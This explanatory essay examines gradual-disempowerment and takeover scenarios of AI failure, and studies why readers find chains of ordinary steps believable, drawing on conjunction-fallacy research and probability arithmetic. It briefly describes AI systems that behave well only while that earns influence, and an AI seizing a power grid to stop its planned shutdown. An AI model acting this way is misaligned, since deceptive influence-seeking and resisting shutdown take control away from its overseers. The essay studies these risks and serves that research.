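# Plausibility and urgency in stories of gradual AI failure

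## What is a gradual AI failure story, and what is the claimed trade-off?

A gradual AI failure story describes a future in which people lose control of their societies, or lose their wellbeing, through many small changes involving artificial intelligence (AI), without a single decisive event. Its usual counterpart is the takeover story, in which AI systems seize control in a short, identifiable episode. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI write both kinds. They have no past catastrophe of this sort to measure, so they rely heavily on scenarios to explain to outsiders what could go wrong and why.

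People often say that readers easily believe stories of gradual AI failure because every step resembles something that already happens in offices and ministries, and that readers stay calm for the same reason. Neither claim about readers is obviously true, and testing them requires knowing what the stories contain.

### Three gradual stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. A campaign that wants Bob's vote can try many messages and keep whichever works. That method can't help Bob work out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure success. Machine learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, makes Bob's vote far easier to win but does much less to help him judge the candidate.

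In Part I of the essay, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more of their work to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. For a while people get richer, and they notice and fix stand-ins that go wrong. As the systems grow more complicated, fixing them gets harder, until people hand that work to machines that also pursue measurable targets. By then a police force may be making people feel safe by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, because the trouble looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Eventually people lose any real ability to influence where their society goes, and Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which people generally agree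 that this has happened.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) tell a broader story with a different cause. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, that dependence ends. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose to firms that do not. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its voters, as is already the case in states that live off oil revenue. Machines increasingly supply news, songs and companionship.

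Each of these declines makes the others harder to stop. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays the money to people who have lost their wages. The payments help, but they leave citizens dependent on the state just when the state has stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or live under laws they cannot follow without a machine's help. The story's endpoint, the catastrophic or irreversible state in which it ends, is a permanent loss of human influence that could plausibly lead to extinction. The account does not require AI systems to plot together or grab power.

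Kulveit and colleagues note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an earlier version of the idea in 2002, a slow "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes human potential or core values. They also concede that a gradual loss of control of civilisation "might sound implausible", and they kept that sentence in the summary for lay readers when they presented the work at a 2025 machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. This counts slightly against the common opinion, because a reader may find each step ordinary and still doubt the outcome.

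*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024; journal version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2025), states the idea most formally. It contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from abrupt, large-scale events. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

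Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals get into people's homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Societies carry on until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, and riots follow. Years of accumulated distrust get in the way of restoring order, and regional conflicts widen into larger wars.

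That last act makes the 2040 story a borderline case, because everything goes wrong on one day and a reader might well remember it as a story about a cyberattack. It still belongs with the gradual stories because it claims that the earlier damage is why societies cannot recover from the shock. But anyone who used it to study how readers respond to gradual decline would have trouble separating that response from their response to the blackout. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region or sector can spread everywhere. This is a reason to expect a collapse to be widespread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, and the endpoint is existential because the collapse is permanent.

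### Pace and content

In takeover stories, people lose control in a single episode. Part II of Christiano's 2019 essay describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as good behaviour earns it. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, automated systems fail in a rapid cascade from which people could not recover. Kasirzadeh's model of the decisive kind is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make them.

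These stories differ from the gradual ones in pace and content, which are easy to confuse. A story can be slow or fast, and its events can be mundane, meaning that they resemble what readers already see, or strange. Part I of Christiano's essay is slow and mundane, while the paperclip story is fast and strange, so comparing only those two makes pace and content look like a single property.

Some fast stories describe familiar events. Kasirzadeh's blackout consists of power cuts, market crashes and riots, which readers know from the news. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, also fits a good deal of familiar office and laboratory work into a few years. By contrast, the economy that Kulveit and colleagues imagine at the extreme of relative disempowerment arrives slowly but is very strange. Almost all of its activity might go into building vast computing infrastructure and running calculations that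 no human understands, for goals that no human has.

Still, slow stories do tend to be mundane, because a slow pace gives offices, courts and markets time to appear in the plot. Christiano's "whimper" requires AI to be in broad use across society before humans lose control, and he says this becomes less likely the faster AI develops. If the transition is fast enough, he expects something closer to the takeover stereotype.

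"Gradual" is also a relative word. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that the process is gradual compared with the standard scenario of sudden loss, but may not take long. He reports that Benjamin Todd, summarising the work of Kulveit and colleagues, said it could happen over perhaps 5 to 10 years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes a forecast that puts an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. These numbers are individual guesses and too unreliable to depend on, but they show that a writer who calls a failure gradual may not mean that it would take generations.

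### A benefits agency in five steps

A civilisation is a hard thing to reason about. The following invented case has the same shape on a smaller scale.

1. An agency that pays disability benefits lets an AI system draft its decisions. A caseworker reads each draft and signs it.
2. The system decides routine claims by itself. Caseworkers keep the difficult ones.
3. The system decides all claims.
4. An AI system hears the appeals as well.
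5. No official is able to judge whether a decision was right, or to reverse it.

An agency might go through these five steps because it has a backlog, its budget is tight, and two caseworkers in neighbouring towns treat the same claim differently. Kulveit and colleagues list similar incentives for governments in general: AI systems can work around the clock, apply a policy more consistently than people do, and may cost less in the long run. They also say that replacing human officials removes the discretion those officials use when they apply a rule, and the ability of others to question them and hold them to account. Machine decisions may be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review may itself depend on more AI. Oversight boards might remain in place but have little control. This is an argument about incentives, not a record of an agency that has gone through the five steps.

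Each of the first four steps is a decision that a minister could announce, but step 5 happens without anyone deciding on it. Experienced caseworkers retire without successors, and the rules grow more intricate because the machines can handle intricate rules. A reader may therefore accept the first four steps because she has seen similar things happen, and then move on to the fifth without noticing that it needs a separate argument.

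The damage at the end of the agency story is also local. Claimants may suffer badly, but a parliament, a court or an angry press could in principle fix one broken agency. A catastrophe on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind would require similar changes in firms, courts, tax offices and armies, leaving no working institution through which people could organise a repair.

### Four words that come apart

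A story's plausibility is how believable it feels to a reader, which can differ from its probability, or how likely its events are. A woman who waited eight months for a benefits decision may find the whole agency story entirely believable. But an agency cannot be more likely to go through all five steps than to take the first. People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake known as the conjunction effect. Christiano similarly admits that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely.

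*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) agrees that the risk is real, but finds little argument in the paper it criticizes that all humans would lose influence if AI systems do what their owners want. It argues that dozens of people control the few leading governments and AI companies, and that these people could have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them that their current course leads to a major catastrophe. It questions why they would then keep competing until they lost their own power. Someone who accepts this objection can still find the story believable for ordinary citizens while giving a low probability to its endpoint, the disempowerment of everybody.

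Concern is how worried a reader says she is, and it is only loosely related to probability. Most people think they will very likely catch a cold this winter but hardly worry about it. The same people may be afraid throughout a flight they know is safe.

Urgency is the sense that one must act now. A thirty-year-old may worry a great deal about dementia without seeing any need to do something about it this week. A tax return due at midnight is urgent but frightens almost nobody. Asking people in a survey how worried they are about AI therefore measures their concern, which could be quite different from their sense of urgency.

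### The trade-off as two claims

The best-known worry about believable stories comes from Christiano, who wrote one himself. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he observed that even when people think about AI accidents, they seem to think of risks they consider "more realistic and less sci fi". He wrote that these risks are much less likely to be existential, and that he sometimes finds them less plausible too. He thought it very possible that this habit would last until existing AI systems posed an existential risk. He also wrote that there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that people consistently reduce this to "more boring stories" that fit better with how they see the world.

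The remark is Christiano's own impression, and he cites no survey to support it. He contrasts realistic risks with science-fictional ones and doesn't address gradual stories as such. He describes which risks people turn to, but doesn't say whether they then feel any need to act. He also doesn't treat boring stories as false. Elsewhere in the same post he rejects Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden defeat by nanotechnology, partly because other AI systems would by then have killed people "in more boring ways" or else transformed human research. He objects to how people choose which risks to discuss. If they choose risks that look familiar, they may end up with the ones whose endpoints are mild.

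Mowshowitz, by contrast, says he had tried for a while to explain gradual disempowerment, with little success. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen, responding to Kulveit and colleagues, answered arguments they had not made. Although the story consists of ordinary steps, it was still hard to get across, even to a well-informed reader. This too is an anecdote, and people can misunderstand an argument for reasons unrelated to its plausibility, but it is some evidence against the idea that gradual stories persuade people easily.

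Stated so that evidence could count against it, the trade-off consists of two claims:

- **Mundane steps raise plausibility.** Of two stories with the same pace and the same endpoint, readers find the one with familiar events more believable.
- **Mundane steps lower urgency.** Of two stories with the same pace and the same endpoint, readers of the one with familiar events feel less need to act now.

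The trade-off combines two claims, that familiar events make a story believable and that they make it feel less urgent, and either could be true without the other. If only the first is true, a writer who wants readers to act can keep to familiar events without losing urgency. If only the second is true, her only reason to use them is that she thinks they are accurate.

A fair test could use the agency story. Half the readers would get the five steps as they stand, and the other half would get a version that takes just as long and leaves officials just as helpless, but with odder events. For example, the system might begin to bargain with other agencies' systems in a language that no official can read. Both groups would then say how believable they found the story and, in a separate question, whether someone ought to act this year. Comparing the agency story with one about a robot coup would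 be easier but much less informative, because pace, content and endpoint would all change together. No known study has compared a gradual and a sudden AI story that match in everything else, so the evidence on both claims has to come from less direct sources.

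## Why does a chain of ordinary steps feel believable?

The best-known evidence on what makes a story seem likely comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people judge likelihood when they can't calculate it. Their research, from the 1970s and early 1980s, wasn't about AI. They concluded that people often judge by representativeness, meaning how well something fits a familiar type or model. Extra detail can improve the fit, so a longer story can seem likelier than a shorter one even though more things have to happen for it to come true. This helps explain why a chain of steps can feel believable, but not why ordinary steps would seem more believable than strange ones.

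### Judging by fit

Suppose a reader reaches the second step of the benefits agency story, where the AI system starts to decide routine claims by itself, and has no figures on how often agencies do this. From the news and her own dealings with agencies, she has the impression that they have backlogs and buy software to clear them. The step closely fits this impression, so it feels likely to her. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman described judgments like this as attribute substitution. A person faces a hard question (how likely is this?) and answers an easier one (how well does this fit?), often without noticing the switch.

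Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, define representativeness as the degree to which an outcome corresponds to a model, such as a person, a coin or the world economy. The two may correspond because they share features or because of what we believe about causes. Suicide doesn't resemble anybody, for example, but it can seem to fit someone we think is disposed to it. Similarly, a new computer system doesn't resemble a budget cut, but it seems like exactly what an agency would buy after one.

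Fit is often a decent guide to likelihood because common things tend to be typical, but a more typical outcome can also be less likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of Stanford students whether it was more representative for a woman at the university to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or more than 135, and 68% chose the narrow range. In another group, 78% said that more women there weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125.

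The conjunction effect makes it easy to detect when people judge probability by fit, because a combination can fit better than one of its parts but can never be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman's most famous test describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

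Two further results suggest that fit is the reason. When students ranked a longer list of statements about Linda by probability, their average rankings almost exactly matched other students' rankings of how well she resembled a typical member of each group (a correlation of 0.98). When Tversky and Kahneman removed the sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

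The error was also hard to remove. When 58 students were given a correct argument from logic and an incorrect one from resemblance, 65% found the incorrect one more convincing. When people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still picked the combination. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% of them still made the error. Tversky and Kahneman point out that they designed these problems to produce the error, so the percentages don't measure how often people make it in ordinary life.

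### Forecasts with a cause built in

Each event in a gradual failure story is supposed to lead to the next, whereas neither of Linda's two attributes is supposed to lead to the other. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments are closer to this kind of story.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The countries could have broken off relations over Poland, a spy scandal or a clash at sea, so the suspension alone had to be at least as probable. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension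 together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Readers of AI scenarios are usually in the same position. They read the story from beginning to end, and nobody asks them to judge its endpoint separately.

The effect also appeared among 245 students. On average, they gave a 2.2% probability to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes such a flood. In another pair of forecasts, estimates for a 30% drop in American oil consumption rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the forecast included a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was weaker than the Polish one because anyone who hears of a large drop in consumption thinks of prices anyway.

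Readers can easily make too much of these ratios. The forecasters' higher figure was more than three times the lower one, but it was still less than half of one percent. A plausible cause made the event seem more likely to the experts, but they still didn't expect it to happen.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If the Soviet army invaded Poland, a break in relations would be fairly likely. People then anchor on that higher probability, which raises their estimate of the chance that both events will happen.

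An added detail can make something seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman found when they asked 147 students about a health survey of men. The students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher, putting it at 45% on average. A separate group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, put it at 59%. The students who made the error had apparently not just misread the second question as this one, since their estimates would then have been closer to 59%.

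Removing the causal link weakens the effect. In a simpler version, 58% of 115 students thought Mr F. was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman then split the two facts between unrelated people, so that Mr F. had had the heart attack and Mr G. was over 55. Only 29% of 90 students made the error in this version. The individual facts were as common as before, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to account for about half of the original errors.

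Some causes do more than others to make an act seem likely. In one problem, students ranked the likelihood of possible findings about a mild-mannered importer who had a conviction for smuggling and was under investigation. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause tends to make an act seem likelier when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely by itself, and doesn't come to mind as soon as the reader hears about the act.

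The benefits agency example can meet all of these conditions. Suppose a reader is told only that in fifteen years no official will be able to judge whether a decision was right, or to reverse it. This seems odd, because it is hard to see why a minister would allow it. Then she learns that the experienced caseworkers retired without successors and that the rules became too intricate for newcomers to learn. Retirement happens in every office, and it explains the loss of control, but few people would have thought of it as a cause. The story with the retirements should therefore seem likelier to her than the outcome alone, even though the agency could also lose control in other ways.

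A reader is likely to judge the steps one at a time. If an agency's system already decides routine claims, she may think it quite possible that the agency would let it decide the rest. Automating the appeals may then seem a small change. Each judgment assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so a reader who finds every step believable has still not judged how likely the agency is to go through all five.

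This explanation also implies that mundane steps don't always make a story more plausible. A mundane step easily meets the condition that the cause be likely by itself, but it may be so obvious that it adds nothing, like the oil price. For example, telling readers that an agency with a tight budget bought cheaper software probably changes few minds. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, a familiar event adds most when the reader would not have guessed where it leads.

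### Imagining and explaining the outcome

Stories also make readers picture events, and Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether this is enough to make an event seem likelier. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more inclined to predict one. Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and had attributed the effect to the causal connections people make when they explain. Carroll suggested instead that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people take this ease as a sign of likelihood, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

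In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found a similar effect with events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

The effect depends on how easily people can picture the event. Sherman, Reynolds and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Imagining it made the illness seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when they were hard to picture, as if the students had taken their difficulty as evidence that it wouldn't happen.

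In a 1991 review of such experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a broader explanation. He proposed that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true can raise their confidence in it, because they then interpret the evidence on that assumption. Reading a scenario fits this description fairly well, since a reader has to accept for the moment that step 3 has happened to follow the agency's appeals system in step 4.

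This suggests that a gradual failure story is more believable at its beginning than at its end. A caseworker signing a draft she has barely read is much easier to picture than a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation, which has no obvious scene or date and might leave daily life looking normal. If the results for the invented illness carry over, readers who try hard to imagine that ending could come to think it less likely. The end of a takeover story may be easier to picture because films have shown it.

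### Do readers mean "probable" or "plausible"?

Psychologists still disagree about why people make errors like the one about Linda, and some think most of them are not errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people in these experiments answer a reasonable question, but a different one from the one the experimenter meant. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. Linda's studies and politics would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so people conclude that the experimenter wants to know which statement suits the description.

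To check this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the German word for "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Fifteen of the students broke the rule when they ranked the statements, and twelve of those fifteen gave no mathematical paraphrase. Only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility".

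Hertwig and Gigerenzer also changed the question by describing 200 women like Linda and asking how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. But 16 of 24 students broke it when asked for the "probability" that one of the 200 women, chosen at random, was a bank teller. The word "probability" itself seemed to make much of the difference.

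They also draw on an experiment by Macdonald and Gilhooly, who asked one group to rank statements about Linda by how probable they were and another group by how believable. The average ranks barely differed. "Bank teller" averaged 5.9 for probability and 5.7 for believability, and "feminist bank teller" averaged 4.6 and 4.8, with lower numbers meaning more probable or believable.

If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, these experiments measure plausibility, which makes them poor evidence that people reason badly about chance but better evidence about stories. On this reading, people who call the five-step agency story "more probable" than its endpoint mean that it is the better-supported account, not necessarily that they expect it to happen more often.

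But this cannot explain everything. Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, without using the word "probability". Among 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on a six-roll sequence over a five-roll sequence contained in it, apparently because the longer one had a larger share of greens. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have thought only the number of reds and greens mattered, not their order, in which case the longer sequence was the right choice. It is harder to attribute the Istanbul forecasters' answers to a misunderstanding, because they were professionals who gave numerical probabilities on a scale marked in percentages.

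The most direct replication partly supports both sides. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman published an experiment they had designed together to settle their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated it with 1,032 participants and a preregistered plan. The effect appeared for Linda even though people were estimating frequencies, so a loose reading of "probable" cannot be the whole cause. Hertwig had suspected that participants might misunderstand the word "and", but they showed no sign of doing so. For a second character, James, the effect did not appear. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The Linda effect is therefore solid, but the James result is a reason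 not to assume that every well-fitting detail produces the same effect.

### Averages, random errors and long stories

Two other explanations don't rely on fit. They also make different predictions about longer stories, which matters here because the experiments typically joined only two events.

Readers may judge a story by roughly averaging how believable its steps are. Suppose a reader feels 80% sure of each of the agency's first four steps and 10% sure of the last. The average is 66%, so the four familiar steps would make up for an ending she hardly believes. With nine such steps before the same ending, the average would be 73%. If readers did this, a writer could make any ending believable by putting enough routine office steps before it.

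The evidence is against simple averaging. Tversky and Kahneman described Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06, and asked 96 students to rank how likely he was to run the second half-mile in under 1:55, finish the mile in under 4 minutes, or do both. Of the students, 48% ranked the combination above both of its parts, but an average cannot be higher than both of the values being averaged. Averaging would also lead people to judge a combination more likely than one of its parts for nearly every pair of events, and for many pairs they rarely make that error. A more recent version gives extra weight to the less likely part and adds some random noise, so a weak ending would lower the judged likelihood of a long story more than it would under simple averaging.

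Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors of memory. In their model a person judges how likely an event is by counting the remembered episodes that contain it, and she misreads each episode with some small probability *d*. If she would have answered *P* with a perfect memory, her answer will on average be

*P* + *d* − 2*dP*.

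The errors pull every answer towards 50%. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and that, with perfect recall, a reader would give a 4% chance that the agency loses control by any route and a 1% chance that it does so through the five steps. With the errors, her answers will average about 13% and 11%. The fourfold difference nearly disappears, and because each answer also varies randomly around its average, she will sometimes rate the five-step story as more likely than losing control by any route.

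Costello and Watts tested the idea by adding people's probability estimates for each of two events, then subtracting their estimates for "both" and for "either". The result should be zero under the rules of probability. It averaged close to zero in two experiments, although the individual estimates were biased. This is hard to explain if people ignore the rules and judge only by fit.

The model explains the Linda result less well. In its simple form, it predicts that at most half of people will make the error, but 85% did. Costello and Watts think confusing features of the original task inflated that figure, and they note that rates fall to between 10% and 50% when people bet or choose among more clearly worded options. *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) cites newer experiments as evidence against the model's account of the error.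 In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2017), Costello and Watts acknowledge that the rate is 80% or more for some events and very low for others, but argue that their account can explain both.

The forecasters' answers are also hard to explain with the simple model. Random errors can make one person rank two events in the wrong order, but they shouldn't make the average estimate for a combination higher than the average for one of its parts. The model can explain that result only if people make more errors about combinations than about single events, an extension that Costello and Watts allow for.

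Random error and fit would affect judgments of long stories differently. If random error is the main cause, readers will overrate a long, improbable story, but they will also overrate its endpoint alone, and extra steps won't make the story seem likelier on average. If fit and causal links are the main cause, an extra step can raise or lower the average rating, depending on how well it is chosen. The results for the forecasters and for Mr F. favour fit and causal links. Random error could still explain some of the remaining mistakes, such as those made by the 29% of students who misjudged the case of Mr F. and Mr G. when nothing linked the two men.

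Fit with a familiar type can't fully explain the error either. Costello and Watts point to experiments in which people made it when judging creatures on other planets, for which they had no familiar type. Others made it when judging two unrelated people in two separate groups.

### What ordinary steps add

None of these explanations gives gradual stories a special advantage. Any detailed story whose events seem to cause one another can seem more believable for the same reasons, and takeover stories are full of causes and motives. For example, the claim that an AI system will seize a country's power grid should seem likelier if the story adds that the system learned its operators planned to shut it down and acted to prevent them. Like the importer's fear that his employee would talk, this motive explains the act, but it also reduces the number of ways in which the takeover could happen. Tversky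 and Kahneman warned about scenarios in general, and quoted Pooh-Bah in *The Mikado*, who adds detail to lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

If ordinary steps are easier to believe, it must be because of what readers compare them with. A reader can compare the agency's first four steps with offices she has dealt with. For a machine that bargains with other machines in a private language, she may have only fiction to go on. Representativeness and ease of imagining should both favour the office. The size of the advantage will depend on the reader and the year, since a few months of news coverage can make a strange event seem ordinary.

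The endpoint of such a story matches no case readers know, because none of them has seen a civilisation permanently lose its influence over its own future. An endpoint where nobody can ever repair anything may also conflict with the cases that made the early steps believable. A reader who pictures a failing agency probably also pictures newspaper stories, a public inquiry and a new minister who promises reform. Public bodies often go wrong, but people usually find out and repair at least some of the damage.

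Tversky and Kahneman found that people doubt a description that seems to contradict itself, even if part of it fits well. When they described a man called Bill as bored by music and playing jazz for a hobby, people correctly judged the combination less probable than either part. By analogy, a reader could believe each step of a gradual story until ordinary institutional trouble becomes permanent, and stop believing there. That would fit Kulveit and colleagues' admission that their thesis might sound implausible. But this is only an analogy between a sentence about Bill and an account of social collapse, and a skilled writer could make the turn less abrupt.

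Both kinds of story have endings without precedent, but readers may doubt them for different reasons. They may find the end of the gradual story too unlike anything they know. The end of the takeover story fits a type of film that almost everyone knows, in which machines turn on their makers. A reader might find it very representative of such films and therefore refuse to treat it as a forecast.

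A single detailed path has another drawback. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. Kulveit and colleagues' endpoint is partly of the second kind, since people could lose influence through firms, states or culture, in many different orders. A writer who picks one route through one agency makes the story easier to believe, but readers who find one weak step may then dismiss the endpoint, even though other routes might lead there.

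Rewording a question can show whether a reader who finds a story believable also expects it to happen. In the heart attack problem, the share of students who broke the rule fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fell into each group instead of asking for percentages. It fell to 11% when the students also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55. We can ask about the agency in the same way. Of 100 agencies that let an AI system draft their decisions this year, how many will let it decide all claims within fifteen years? In how many of those will no official be able to reverse a decision? A reader who finds every step of the story believable may still give numbers that shrink quickly from one question to the next.

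## If every step is likely, how likely is the whole story?

A reader can think each of the five steps in the benefits agency story likely and still have to conclude that the whole story probably won't happen. The chance that several events all happen is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, multiplied by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Mathematicians call this the chain rule. For five steps, A₁ to A₅, it reads

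*P*(all five) = *P*(A₁) × *P*(A₂ | A₁) × *P*(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × *P*(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃) × *P*(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄),

where the upright bar means "given that".

### Three versions of the agency

The table applies the rule to the agency under three assumptions. The figures are invented for illustration. Each one is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have happened.

| Effect of the earlier steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All five |
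|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| They make later steps likelier | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| They provoke opposition | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

In the first version, a reader would call each of the five steps likely, even though the whole story has only a one-in-three chance of happening. The second version assumes momentum, because an agency that has bought the system, rewritten its forms and let its caseworkers go has less reason to stop and is less able to. In the third, claimants sue, the staff union strikes and a minister loses her seat over a wrongly refused claim, so each step makes the next one harder.

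The three versions begin almost identically, so an observer who sees a real agency take the first two steps learns little about which version it is following. Yet the momentum version is about nine times as likely to reach the end as the version with opposition.

Readers can easily overlook the words "given that", but without them the chances of the individual steps don't settle the chance of the whole story. Suppose a reader considers five events separately and gives each an 80% chance. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each event fails to happen in 20. If all the failures fall in the same 20 futures, all five events happen in the other 80. If no two failures fall in the same future, every future contains a failure, and the five events never all happen. The chance of all five could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Some of the agency's steps can't happen without others, since an agency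 that decides all claims by machine also decides the routine ones by machine. But a government could automate appeals and keep its experienced staff, or lose those staff and still have people decide appeals.

### Many routes to one endpoint

These calculations give the probability of one exact story. The agency could reach the same endpoint, in which no official can judge or reverse a decision, by other routes. A software supplier might refuse to let officials inspect its system, or Parliament might make automated decisions final to cut legal costs. The endpoint is therefore at least as likely as the most likely route to it, and usually more likely. A critic who shows that the caseworkers probably won't retire without successors has shown only that one route is unlikely.

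The size of the increase depends on how much the routes overlap. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 10% chance. If no two can happen together, we can add their chances, and the endpoint has a 30% chance. If they are independent, some futures contain two or three of them, and we should count those futures only once. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Now suppose all three routes require the same deep budget cut, which has a 20% chance, and that after the cut each independently has a 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of the endpoint falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%.

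For a whole society, the endpoint also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people who survive as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and will never again have realistic means to restore it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so dependence on AI doesn't meet the definition by itself. Permanence therefore adds a sixth factor to the chain. If the agency had a 62% chance of completing the five steps and then a 10% chance of never recovering, the chance of permanent loss by this route would be about 6%. The definition also allows disempowerment to overlap with extinction, so a forecaster who adds her estimates for the two may count some futures twice.

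Humans would also have to lose control of several domains at once to lose control of a civilisation. If the economy, culture and the state each have a 30% chance of slipping out of human control, and the three risks are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one does but less than a 3% chance that all three do. If they always fail together, both figures are 30%. If each decline makes the others harder to stop, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a total loss of control is much more likely than if the risks were independent. Their conclusion depends more on these links between domains than on how familiar any step within one domain is, and readers have less experience of the links.

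### Two warnings from Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about errors in both directions. In *Burdensome Details*, he asks how the forecasters in Istanbul could have avoided their error when none of them saw both forecasts. He thinks they should have been wary of the word "and" and felt every added detail as a burden.

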